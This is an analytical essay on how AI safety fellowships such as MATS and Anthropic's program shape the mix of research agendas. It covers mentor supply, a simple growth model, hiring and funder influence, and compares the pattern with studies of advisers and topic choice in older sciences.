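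Measuring this properly would require comparing fellows from different streams, not just counting who stayed. If 60% of former interpretability fellows and 15% of fellows from other streams work on interpretability two years later, then training in the subject is associated with a difference of 45 percentage points. Part of that difference would come from applicants' existing interests, because people who like interpretability apply to interpretability streams.

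MATS could use its records of applicants' preferences to partly separate the effect of fellows' original interests from the effect of their training. In summer 2026, only 37% of the people who accepted an offer joined their first-choice stream. Some of the others must have wanted an interpretability mentor and ended up on another agenda. If most of these fellows return to interpretability afterwards, their original interests matter more than their training. If most stay on the agenda where MATS placed them, mentors have a strong effect on careers, and so does the number of places each mentor can offer.

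### What employers look for

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Senior supervisors are scarce, so the organisations looked for people who could work with little supervision. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague who had worked with them, and gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications.

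This kind of hiring can tie fellows to their mentor's agenda even if nobody intends it to. A bad hire takes up months of a senior researcher's time, so employers prefer someone whom a trusted colleague has already supervised. For most fellows, the best person to vouch for them is their mentor. The mentor's recommendation most influences people who know the mentor, many of whom work on the same agenda. A fellow who wants to change subject may lose the advantage of that recommendation.

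The interviews support the parts of this argument about scarce supervision and trusted recommendations. The rest is a plausible inference that nobody seems to have tested. MATS also has an interest in concluding that fellowships are important for hiring, since it runs one. But Kidd said employers face the same problem. Some managers at OpenAI and Anthropic supervise 10 to 20 people, so they ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management.

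Recommendations matter when people apply to MATS, too. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that streams ranked 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. But applicants who know such a referee have usually done some relevant work already. Among Empirical track applicants who reached the third stage, having such a referee predicted ranking only weakly. Someone who knew only whether each applicant had one could pick the ranked applicant from a ranked and unranked pair about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

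According to MATS, application references were only modestly related to how well mentors later rated a fellow, and the rest of the application accounted for most of that relationship. Employers get a more informative reference from a mentor who has supervised the fellow for months. But the interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

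In the 2025 survey, 21 alumni named a reference from their mentor as one of the ways MATS had helped their careers. More named better research or technical skills (32), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24).

People can get hired without a mentor's help. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* reported advice from 38 leaders of organisations in the field, who strongly encouraged applicants to publish their work, including blog posts, videos and software. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person enough background in AI safety for many jobs other than technical research. So a mentor's recommendation probably matters most for technical research jobs, which are the most likely to lead to mentoring on a technical agenda.

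The people MATS interviewed wanted each fellow to leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This could make it easier to switch agendas, because these qualities are useful on almost any agenda. If mentors rated them consistently, an employer could trust the evaluation without knowing the mentor personally.

### Fellowships at AI companies

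When an AI company runs its own fellowship, the mentor's employer is also the fellow's most likely future employer. Anthropic's fellowship began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Fellows work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities. They choose a project proposed by Anthropic's researchers and develop it with their mentor.

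More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished by the time Anthropic published that figure, more than 50 had joined the company. That is about a twelfth of the 600 technical safety researchers that Stephen McAleese counted in the field in 2025. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows do safety work elsewhere, but it hasn't published how many or who employs them.

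Anthropic's job advertisement for the program lists interest in a full-time role among the signs of a good fit. The high hiring rate therefore partly reflects whom the company selects, and some of these people might have got a job there without a fellowship. For the company, the program works like a four-month job interview, though more than 65% of fellows have also published work from it.

A company can also widen the range of research it supports. Anthropic's examples for the pilot were adversarial robustness (making models harder to trick), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and scalable oversight. The program now also covers AI control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, security, and model welfare (whether AI systems have interests that matter morally). The program is for empirical research, and its list of areas does not include agent foundations. A mathematician who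 wants to study the nature of agency has no comparable route into a job at the company.

The MATS megastream works similarly. Anthropic runs the pitch session, and fellows then have about a week to try out projects before stating their preferences. Many get funding and further mentoring to finish the project after the program, and MATS says they often end up at organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. MATS doesn't say how often, or how many work for the person who proposed their project.

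OpenAI (2026) announced its own fellowship in April as a pilot for outside researchers. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors for nearly five months, remotely or from Constellation's offices in Berkeley, and must produce something substantial such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They get credits to use OpenAI's models but have no access to its internal systems, which should make it easier to continue their projects elsewhere. The priority areas include evaluations, robustness, oversight of AI agents, privacy and serious misuse.

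OpenAI asks applicants for references, so the program may favour people who already know someone in research. The announcement doesn't mention jobs at the company. The first fellows don't finish until February 2027, so there are no outcomes yet to compare with Anthropic's. If few OpenAI fellows join the company but many stay on the agenda they worked on there, that would show that mentoring can keep people on an agenda without a job at the mentor's employer.

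### A simple model of fellows becoming mentors

If some fellows become mentors on the agenda they trained in, an agenda with larger streams will gain mentors faster. A simple equation describes this:

next year's mentors = this year's mentors × (1 − d + f × p)

Here d is the share of mentors who stop each year, f is the number of fellows per mentor each year, and p is the share of fellows who become mentors. In the model, new mentors start a year after their fellowship and stay on the same agenda, and there are always enough suitable applicants and money.

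Suppose agendas A and B start with 10 mentors each. On both, 10% of mentors leave each year and 10% of fellows become mentors, but each mentor on A takes four fellows a year and each mentor on B takes two. These numbers are invented.

In the first year, A loses one mentor and trains 40 fellows, four of whom become mentors, so it ends with 13 mentors. B also loses one but trains 20 fellows and gains two mentors, so it ends with 11. After five years, A has about 37 mentors and B about 16. Even if nobody decides that A is more valuable, its share of the mentors rises from 50% to 70%, and its share of the fellows from 67% to 82%.

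An agenda grows in this model only if f × p is greater than d. Here that means more than one fellow per mentor each year, so both agendas grow. If only 2% of fellows became mentors, both would shrink, and A would shrink more slowly. Changing other assumptions narrows the gap by different amounts:

| Assumption changed | Mentors on A after five years | Mentors on B after five years | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
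| None | 37 | 16 | 70% |
| 5% of fellows become mentors, not 10% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| Fellows take three years to become mentors | 16 | 11 | 59% |
| Five mentors join each agenda from outside every year | 82 | 47 | 64% |
| A quarter of new mentors switch to the other agenda | 30 | 22 | 58% |
| Half of new mentors switch | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The last two rows show why it matters how many fellows stay on their agenda. If half of the new mentors switch, each agenda gains the same number every year. A's lead then stops growing, even though its streams are larger and its fellows are as likely to become mentors as before.

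### Real values for the model

Stream sizes are the easiest input to find. In the winter 2024-25 MATS cohort, interpretability mentors averaged 2.6 fellows each, and mentors on the agency track averaged 1.7. If A and B had streams of those sizes and the other numbers stayed the same, A would have about 21 mentors after five years and B about 14, so A's share would reach only 60%. These stream sizes are for one cohort, and a mentor who taught two cohorts in a year would train twice as many people.

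The departure rate is less certain, and it may be much higher than 10%. MATS had 15 mentors in summer 2023, and only seven of the 20 mentors in the following cohort had taught before. At least eight of the 15 therefore didn't return that winter, which suggests that a single program can't count on keeping its mentors. Some may have come back later or taught at another program, so the share who stop mentoring altogether each year could be lower.

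The most important input is the share of fellows who become mentors, which MATS doesn't seem to have published. At least five former fellows have mentored there: Panickssery, Hoogland, Arthur Conmy, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Paul Riechers of Simplex. The true number is surely higher, since these names come only from interviews and publicity. Other former fellows have mentored elsewhere, such as Bloom at LASR Labs.

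Even so, 10% may be too high for MATS alone. A tenth of its first 446 fellows would be about 45 people. If all of them were still mentoring at MATS in summer 2026, they would have made up nearly half of its 100 mentors. That isn't impossible, but MATS took nearly four years to train those fellows, whereas the model assumes they start mentoring after one year.

MATS's recent growth in mentors also seems to have come mostly from outside its own fellows. The program had 57 mentors in summer 2025 and 100 a year later. If 10% of the 57 had left, it would have needed about 49 new ones. If a tenth of the 98 fellows from summer 2025 had become mentors, they would have filled only about 10 of those places. Fellows from earlier cohorts may have filled more, and part of the increase may come from the many co-mentors in group streams. But most of the new mentors were probably established researchers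 who had never been MATS fellows. An agenda with small streams can therefore still grow quickly if people move into it from universities or companies.

The model also leaves out how mentors are selected. MATS now rejects most mentor applicants, so the number of mentors doesn't necessarily grow when a former fellow applies. If MATS limited each agenda to a fixed number of mentors, A's extra graduates would compete for the same places or teach at other programs. They would still affect the mix indirectly, because a larger pool of applicants makes it easier to fill an agenda's places with strong mentors.

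### What could break the loop

A fellow usually needs several years of experience and a fairly secure job before becoming a mentor, and such jobs are scarce. The three people without work after the 2024 extension are the clearest examples of fellows who could not yet mentor. MATS also heard from some large, established organisations that had enough senior staff to take on more people but couldn't get approval for new posts.

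A shortage of jobs slows the growth of every agenda, but it can also make the agendas more unequal in size. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and the nonprofit FAR.AI was doubling. Fellows on the agendas these organisations hire for can gain experience and become supervisors there. Fellows on an agenda without a growing employer may spend the same years applying for grants, however good their research is.

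People also change fields. In the 2024 survey, some alumni were doing PhDs, working in policy or doing research unrelated to alignment. About 10% of MATS alumni who graduated before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety start-up. A founder who hires people to work on their old mentor's agenda strengthens the loop, while one who starts a new line of research, as Hoogland did, uses training from one agenda to help another grow.

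AI agents could weaken the loop by taking over the work beginners usually learn on. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers could tell when AI-written code was badly designed, but junior ones often accepted it, and someone had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years.

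In the model, delegating experiments to AI agents could reduce both the number of fellows each mentor takes and the share of fellows who become mentors. A researcher who can give ten small experiments to agents has less reason to spend hours each week supervising a newcomer. The agenda might produce more research for a while but run short of mentors later. This would probably affect agendas built on experiments first, and they tend to have the larger streams, so the gap between agendas could narrow.

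But AI agents may also help beginners. Kidd pointed out that young people who use the newest tools every day can have an advantage over more experienced people who don't. A fellow who spends less time writing code could try more ideas in ten weeks and learn sooner which ones were worth trying. Mentors could then spend more time teaching judgment, which employers expected to become more important.

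AI could also change which kind of researcher gets hired. When MATS did its interviews, technical organisations mostly wanted "iterators", who can quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. That demand favours fellows who stay on their mentor's agenda. Most of these organisations expected "connectors", who start new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. Kidd expected managers to be the most sought-after group, and advised strong iterators not to give up their work to look for a new paradigm.

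If employers start hiring more connectors, the best jobs may go to fellows who can leave their mentor's agenda and begin another. But these forecasts are only impressions. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, John Teichman, who had done the new interviews, replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. He thought the broad types of researcher still seemed right, but that demand was shifting towards people who could come up with new ideas.

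## How program directors and funders steer the mix

An agenda with large streams tends to train more of the next mentors, but the people who run and fund fellowships can counteract this. In 2024 MATS decided it had too much interpretability. By the following winter, the share of fellows working on it had fallen from 44% to 23%.

### Interpretability's share since 2023

In summer 2023, about a fifth of the final projects at MATS were on mechanistic interpretability, and a third were on evaluations or demonstrations of risky behaviour. One reader found this too narrow. They suspected that MATS preferred projects with quick, clear feedback to more speculative and neglected ones, and guessed that both shares should be at most half as large. MATS disagreed, describing itself as mainly a program for "prosaic" alignment, or research on AI built with roughly today's methods. It thought the most promising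 projects were often those that researchers could keep testing empirically.

The next cohort was much more concentrated. At its closing symposium, 37% of the talks were on mechanistic interpretability and 52% were on interpretability of some kind, which took up the whole first day. Of the fellows, 44% worked on interpretability. The closest available comparison, between the summer's projects and the winter's talks, suggests that mechanistic interpretability's share almost doubled in six months. MATS had not announced that it aimed to increase this share, but most of that winter's mentors were new, and some who had taught other subjects, including John Wentworth, did not return.

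MATS concluded that it had too much mechanistic interpretability. For summer 2024, it planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. But the cohort also grew to about 90 fellows, so 35% would have been about 32 people, up from about 28 the winter before. The number fell only in winter 2024-25, when 18 of the 77 fellows were in interpretability streams. MATS wrote that it had "deliberately rebalanced its research portfolio" for that cohort.

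| Cohort | What the figure measures | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects, mechanistic interpretability only | about 20% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Talks, mechanistic interpretability only | 37% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Talks, all interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research, as planned | 35% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows in interpretability streams | 23% |
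| Summer 2025 | Posters on the interpretability track | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | Fellows named on those posters | 18% |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams that MATS sorted by subject | 25% |

The summer 2025 figures come from counting the posters in MATS's published project catalogue. It lists 71 posters, 11 of them on the interpretability track. Fellows often shared a poster, so a count of people is closer to the earlier measures. The posters name 88 fellows, 16 of whom worked on interpretability.

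Most of the fall in interpretability fellows since winter 2023-24 happened outside Neel Nanda's stream. He supervised 10 of the roughly 28 interpretability fellows that winter and 8 of the 16 in summer 2025. The number working with other mentors fell from about 18 to 8, and two of those 8 were with Arthur Conmy, Nanda's former fellow. MATS selects mentors using expert ratings and feedback about returning mentors, so one would expect it to cut its most prominent mentor's stream less than others. As a result, newcomers who enter interpretability through MATS are more likely than before to learn Nanda's version of it.

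Meanwhile, oversight and control grew from 17% of fellows' research in winter 2023-24 to 31% of fellows in winter 2024-25 and 34% of those named on posters in summer 2025. MATS had planned to reduce interpretability to about that share, but it does not seem to have called oversight and control over-represented. It may have good reasons to want more of this research, but it has moved from one large agenda towards another as well as spreading its places more evenly.

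The series is harder to continue after that. The winter 2026 cohort had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors, according to MATS (2026), but interpretability is now part of the Empirical track instead of having its own. The best available figure for summer 2026 is 8 interpretability streams out of the 32 empirical streams that MATS sorted by subject. This count excludes Nanda's stream and all theory and governance streams, so it isn't comparable with the 23% or the 18%.

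The meaning of the "interpretability" label has changed too. Since Nanda turned to practical safety problems, his fellows may do a whole project by reading a model's written reasoning. One interpretability project in the summer 2025 catalogue used language models to search for biases in other models, with no mention of their internals. At least four posters on other tracks described work with internals or weights, such as monitoring a model or steering its behaviour. Adding those four would raise interpretability's share of posters from 15% to 21%. Some of the apparent fall could therefore come from a change in how MATS classifies the work, though probably not most of it.

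### Why MATS turned away interpretability mentors

MATS wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" so that the program would still do some good if several agendas failed. It pointed out that the value of adding a mentor depends on who is already in the cohort.

A program can have a better chance of backing a success if it splits its mentors between agendas than if it puts them all on the most promising one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that agenda A has a 30% chance of leading to something that makes AI much safer, agenda B has a 25% chance, and the two are independent. The program has room for two mentors. If both work on A and the second adds nothing to its chances, the program has a 30% chance of backing a success. With one mentor on each agenda, it has about a 48% chance. The program should therefore give its second place to a mentor working on B, even though any advisor comparing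 the agendas one at a time would prefer A.

The conclusion depends on how much the second mentor adds. If another mentor would raise A's chance from 30% to 50%, the program should put both on A. So people who disagree about how much interpretability a program needs may agree about how promising interpretability is, and differ only on whether adding more people would still help it much.

MATS also worried about steering the field unintentionally, and a similar calculation shows how far it could have done so. Suppose that a fifth of the roughly 500 technical researchers worked on interpretability, that MATS ran four cohorts of 60 over two years, and that 80% of fellows kept working on the same agenda. Ignoring everyone else who joined or left the field, interpretability's share would rise from 20% to about 27% if 44% of each cohort worked on it, and to about 21% if 23% did. A program this size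 can therefore noticeably change the field if it keeps the same mix for a few years, though one lopsided cohort matters little.

A program can change its mix by choosing between mentors only if more apply than it needs. In summer 2023, MATS turned away only about two of the people who had expressed interest in mentoring, so its mix largely reflected who had volunteered. In winter 2024-25, it turned away more than half of its 87 mentor applicants. For summer 2025, it had 115 applicants, and a reader who counted the mentors on its website estimated that it had accepted 47% of them.

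The timing makes it hard to tell whether MATS staff or advisors reduced interpretability's share. MATS announced that it intended to reduce the share in spring 2024, before it had a board of advisors. The board then rated the applicants for winter 2024-25, and interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate of any track. If the advisors gave interpretability applicants low scores, MATS could have reached its goal just by following their ratings. If they gave high scores, staff must have turned down people the advisors liked. MATS hasn't published the scores, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

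### The search for governance mentors

MATS could more easily cut an agenda with too many mentors than build up one with too few. Its early searches for governance mentors found few interested people.

Akash, the reader who argued that MATS had too little governance, called the fellows' interests "a function of the program and its selection process". Akash also argued that MATS could add more value in AI policy, which was badly neglected, than by supplying the leading AI companies, where many fellows hoped to work. Those companies were already very popular and could pay far more than governments, so Akash thought they would probably find good people without help from MATS. Akash would have added many governance mentors and moved MATS towards ERA's mix, in which two-thirds of fellows worked on governance.

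Ryan Kidd, who replied for MATS, said that the program was considering a larger shift in its mix, but that "available mentors are clearly a limiting constraint". MATS had enough money for its summer plans and would have expanded governance the next winter if more strong mentors had appeared. Kidd didn't claim that the existing mix was ideal, but he denied that the program was giving up any significant opportunity to help governance. Besides recruiting, it was offering support to policy organisations and considering formats that governance researchers might find easier to join.

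ERA's example only partly supports Akash's case, because it shows that one fellowship can fill most of its places with governance projects, but not that two large fellowships could do so at once. If MATS had recruited a mentor away from ERA, MATS would have had a more balanced cohort, but the field would have had no more governance mentoring. Kidd said that if ERA closed, MATS would try to support many of ERA's mentors. The right mix for one program therefore depends on what the others are doing, and a program that looks lopsided by itself may be supporting work that the others don't.

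By winter 2024-25 there was no longer a shortage of people willing to mentor governance research, but only 8 of that winter's 77 fellows worked on the subject, as did 8 of the 88 named in the summer 2025 catalogue. A separate security track had another 8, some of them on closely related questions, such as how an AI company could prove that it was complying with an international agreement. The latest stream list suggests more growth. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, which covers the cohort starting in January 2027, lists 62 streams, 12 of them (19%) on the Policy and Governance track. Governance streams have been small in the past, so their share of fellows may be lower.

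Kidd also suggested why applicants might prefer technical work at a company even if a program offered them something else. People drawn to AI safety often want to solve the central problem themselves, and some see policy as buying time for others to solve it. Company jobs tend to offer better pay and conditions. Someone who is already good at machine learning may also be better suited to experiments. He asked whether there were enough junior policy jobs to justify training many more people for them. A program director can add places on an agenda but may be unable to create the jobs that fellows will need afterwards.

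### How funders affect the mix

In 2023 MATS said that its choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". It largely agreed with those preferences but was seeking a wider range of funders so that it could support more speculative research. MATS listed its main donors for 2024 as Open Philanthropy, the Foresight Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, one individual, and several people who gave through the funding platform Manifund. It did not say how much each gave, and one donor could have provided most of the money, so the length of the list is weak evidence of independence.

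A funder can shift the mix of agendas without rejecting any mentor. MATS raised more money when funders were keen on its mentors, and more money meant more fellows. Suppose MATS has to choose between two equally good candidate mentors, and a major donor is excited about only one. Choosing that one might pay for two extra places, some of which could go to other agendas. MATS could reasonably make that choice every time, and the mix would gradually come to match the donor's taste without anyone giving an instruction.

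Funders also affected what happened after the program. In winter 2023-24, 42 fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for funding to continue their research in the extension, and the fund approved 30. Every fellow had written a research plan midway through the program, in a format that MATS designed around the fund's application form. This was useful practice, and fellows became much more confident about applying for grants, but it also taught them all to describe their work in one grantmaker's terms. MATS did not publish the approvals by agenda, so outsiders cannot check whether the fund favoured some agendas.

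Another commenter on the winter 2023-24 results thought that MATS's applicants already leaned heavily towards the kind of people who would work at a leading AI company, partly because funders had favoured research that could be done there. If so, a program that selected the best applicants regardless of subject would still reproduce the funders' preferences.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The areas ranged from tests of AI control to the theory of which solutions training tends to find. Publishing such a list can widen the mix of research by showing that money is available for subjects researchers might have thought too obscure. It can also narrow the mix, since anyone whose agenda is missing has a reason to redescribe their work or change it.

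Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Studying People to Study AI* that calls for proposals on technical topics discourage researchers who work with human participants before they have written anything. They cite OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project as examples. But one researcher they interviewed, who reviews grant applications, had seen funders become more open to research on AI's social effects.

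The same people sometimes steer programs and make grants. Kidd, who became chief executive of MATS in 2026, also recommends grants through Manifund and advises or sits on the boards of several other organisations that train or support newcomers. Experienced program directors naturally take on such roles, and the overlap helps programs avoid duplicating one another, but it also makes the programs' judgments less independent. If ten programs misjudge an agenda for different reasons, some of their errors will cancel out, but they won't if all ten have taken the same advice.

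### Programs designed to widen the mix

Newcomers usually join an established mentor's agenda, but some programs have tried to avoid this. In 2022, the AI company Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to develop their own alignment ideas. PIBBSS recruits researchers from fields that study intelligent behaviour in nature and society and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. At AI Safety Camp, small teams work part-time on projects that a wide range of people propose and lead.

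Refine reduced the influence of existing agendas, PIBBSS changes who applies, and AI Safety Camp lets more people lead a project. None of these approaches guarantees a lasting effect on the field's mix of agendas. A biologist who spends a summer at PIBBSS and then joins an interpretability team adds a new perspective to interpretability, but not a new agenda. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare what participants worked on a few years later with the work of similar people who had gone to an ordinary fellowship.

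MATS has tried to widen its mix by adding tracks. The first fellows on its Biosecurity and its Founding and Field-Building tracks started in September 2026 and finished on 4 December, so it is too early for results. One biosecurity stream in MATS's *Autumn 2026* studies physical defences against engineered pathogens, including how to stockpile and distribute protective equipment. Another uses mathematical models to compare the cost-effectiveness of measures against pandemics, especially in scenarios where AI has made biological weapons easier to create.

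A new track can bring in mentors who would never have applied to a program for alignment research. The winter 2027 list already has nine biosecurity streams, compared with six on theory. The biosecurity streams widen the range of AI safety work at MATS but add little to the range of alignment research, because a fellow who works on protective equipment isn't studying whether models pursue the goals their developers intended.

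The theory streams are more informative about the mix within alignment, and less encouraging. Four of the six also appear on the Empirical track. Only the Alignment Research Center and Richard Ngo have streams listed under Theory alone, and Abram Demski's agent foundations stream, which ran in summer 2026, isn't on the list. One missing mentor may mean very little, since people take breaks, but an agenda with so few mentors can lose much of its presence in a cohort when one is away, even as the whole program becomes more varied.

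The Founding and Field-Building track could eventually matter more to small agendas. MATS intends it for people who want to start organisations and programs, and its winter mentors include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone. Singular learning theory kept going partly because its leaders had founded an organisation that could employ people. If founders on the new track do the same for other neglected agendas, they will create jobs that a fellowship can't. But they could equally start companies that hire for agendas that are already large.

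### Narrow methods as well as narrow subjects

A program can cover many subjects but study them all with the same methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, and interviewed 17 of them, about research with human participants. This includes experiments, surveys and interviews on how AI affects people. In every discipline they compared, researchers thought such methods would be useful more often than they used them. Technical researchers saw less advantage in them than social researchers did, and collaborated less with other disciplines.

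Several interviewees described mentors as gatekeepers. One interviewee's mentors opposed working with human subjects. A PhD student's adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark scores, so the student planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while adding the questions they thought important.

Bo and colleagues write that AI safety fellowships "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity" and recommend adding tracks for human research. This is their interpretation, since the survey did not measure fellowships, but the summer 2025 MATS catalogue supports it. None of the 71 poster summaries describes an experiment, survey or interview study with people. The closest is a competition in which people tried to break the safeguards of AI agents, but its purpose was to test the agents.

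Lack of time and money may hold back human research more than dislike of the methods does. Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate how much various obstacles had affected them, on a scale from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3, compared with 1.3 for preferring not to do such research. One interviewee had needed about $300,000 for a study of how people work with AI, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. However, the survey recruited mainly through one conference, and the people who agreed to an interview were probably sympathetic to human research. More sceptical researchers might have given dislike of the methods a higher score.

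A fellowship's schedule probably limits its mix of projects, whoever the mentors are. A fellow who wants to study how people come to depend on a chatbot has to design the study, get ethical approval and recruit participants before collecting any data, which may take most of a ten-week program. A fellow who tests a language model can start on the first day. MATS's extension of 6 to 12 months would leave enough time for a study with people, but fellows have to show promise in the main program first, and that requirement favours projects that produce something quickly.

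## What other sciences show about advisers and choice of topic

No one has run a controlled study of mentor supply in alignment, such as one that gives extra places to randomly chosen agendas. The best substitutes are natural experiments in older sciences, where an outside event suddenly changed conditions for some researchers but not for similar ones. An emigration, a series of deaths and a political purge each changed who worked on a subject, for reasons that had little to do with how promising the subject was.

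### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. They had worked largely apart from Western colleagues and had different specialities. Differential equations, for example, accounted for about 18% of Soviet papers in the late 1980s but only 5% of American ones. Some fields of American mathematics therefore suddenly gained many experts, while others gained hardly any.

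*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compares these two groups. It calls the ten fields with the most Soviet papers "Soviet-style" and sorts Americans who were already publishing before 1992 by the field of their first paper. Before the influx, people who had started in a Soviet-style field had a 30 to 35% chance of writing each later paper outside those fields. By 2005 the chance was about 50%. People who had started elsewhere showed no similar change. After controlling for experience and differences between individuals, the paper finds a relative rise of about 12 percentage points in moves away from Soviet-style fields after the influx.

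Part of that rise was probably due to a worldwide change in fashion. Mathematicians in other countries, which received proportionally fewer émigrés, moved in the same direction by about 9 points. Borjas and Doran assumed that fashion affected every country equally and used the difference to estimate that the influx caused a rise of about 7.5 points in the United States.

Newcomers also avoided the crowded fields. About 33% of new American mathematicians published their first paper in a Soviet-style field in 1989, compared with about 22% in 2007. Relative to newcomers in the rest of the world, the American share fell by 5.5 percentage points after 1992. If newcomers simply worked on whatever the available experts could teach, we would expect the share to have risen.

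The likely reason is that the émigrés competed with newcomers for jobs. In a survey of academic hiring in 1991-92, people from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union made up 13% of newly hired faculty. A fellowship mentor, by contrast, brings funded places for newcomers. The Soviet case is therefore weak evidence on whether mentors attract fellows, but it suggests what could happen afterwards, when many fellows from one agenda apply for the same few jobs.

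The most productive 1% or so of mathematicians in Soviet-style fields mostly stayed in them, perhaps because they gained the most from working near other experts. For those who left, the average time to publish a first paper outside these fields rose from 2.3 years before the influx to 5.1 years after it. Borjas and Doran could not tell whether moving caused the delays or whether people moved because they were already struggling to publish.

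### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a field when a prominent expert dies. Their sample was 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. For each paper that one of these scientists had led in the last five years of life, the researchers defined a small subfield of papers with similar content. They compared these 3,076 subfields with about 31,000 others whose leading scientists were still alive, matched on the scientist's age and the original paper's journal, year and citations, among other things.

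After a scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance. Most of the new contributors came from outside the subfield. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere, and their work was unusually influential. Among people who had never worked with the dead scientist, the number of papers in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%.

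The scientists apparently did not keep outsiders away by controlling money or journals, since only three of the 452 sat on grant panels of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in their last five years, and only three edited journals. More outsiders arrived after the deaths of the most cited scientists, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often when the scientist's surviving collaborators had influence over funding or publication, though many of these differences were not statistically significant.

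The total amount of work hardly changed, so these scientists had affected who worked on a subject, and with what ideas, more than how much work it received. An alignment founder could have a similar effect without changing an agenda's headcount, so cohort shares are an incomplete test of founder effects, including the apparent one in mechanistic interpretability.

The study doesn't measure the effect on students, because the co-authors included colleagues as well as former trainees. It also doesn't prove that prominent scientists harm their fields, because the outsiders' new papers largely replaced work they would have done elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues also thought that some gatekeeping might help a field in its early years, when people need shared assumptions and methods to build on one another's work. Most alignment agendas are at about that stage.

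### Students who lost their professors

In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had dismissed 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while 15 of the country's 33 mathematics departments lost none.

Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to study 690 people who completed mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors' work. He then compared how students' results changed in affected and unaffected departments.

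An improvement of one standard deviation in faculty quality, a typical difference between departments, had large effects. It raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, compared with an average of 24%. It also raised the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points, compared with an average of 19%, and added 6.3 lifetime citations to an average of about 11.

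Established researchers depended less on their departments. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study of the dismissals, found that the quality of local colleagues did not affect professors' productivity, though the quality of their co-authors did. Its explanation for the difference is that young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university.

Waldinger measured students' career success and the quality of whole departments, but not students' topics or the quality of individual advisers. Good teaching could still make an agenda grow through the selection effect that Wentworth described. An agenda whose mentors help fellows get results would keep more fellows, even if the mentors never persuaded anyone that the agenda was important.

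### How closely students follow their advisers

Researchers can measure how similar a student's topic is to an adviser's. Patsali, Pezzoni and Visentin used neural networks to compare the abstracts of French doctoral theses in science and engineering with what the students' supervisors published at the time. They studied students who graduated between 1995 and 2013, and treated a thesis that differed from the supervisor's work as a sign of independence. MATS could compare its fellows' papers with their mentors' in the same way.

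Students look for advisers who share their interests, so, as with fellows, similar topics alone would not show influence. A better test would use an event like the German dismissals to compare students who lost their adviser with similar students who did not. If only those who lost their adviser changed topic, the adviser had probably influenced their choice.

There is also some evidence about whether students benefit from following an adviser's topic. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who had published more than a million papers. According to *What does a great mentor actually give you?* (2026), a blog post about their study, telling a new PhD student to find a great mentor is good advice, but telling them to do what the mentor does is close to the opposite.

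The most capable students may be more willing to choose their own topics, so this doesn't prove that leaving an adviser's topic helps. But if the same pattern holds in alignment, the fellows most likely to become prominent mentors are also among the most likely to leave the agenda they trained on. That would weaken the loop in which large streams produce the next mentors.

None of these comparisons shows how much an adviser changes what a student works on, which would be the most useful figure to apply to fellowships.

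### The price of changing direction

The NIH sometimes invites proposals on topics it wants scientists to study. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these invitations to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. Scientists were more likely to apply when more money was available, but the topic's similarity to their earlier work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times as much effect as being at the 80th percentile.

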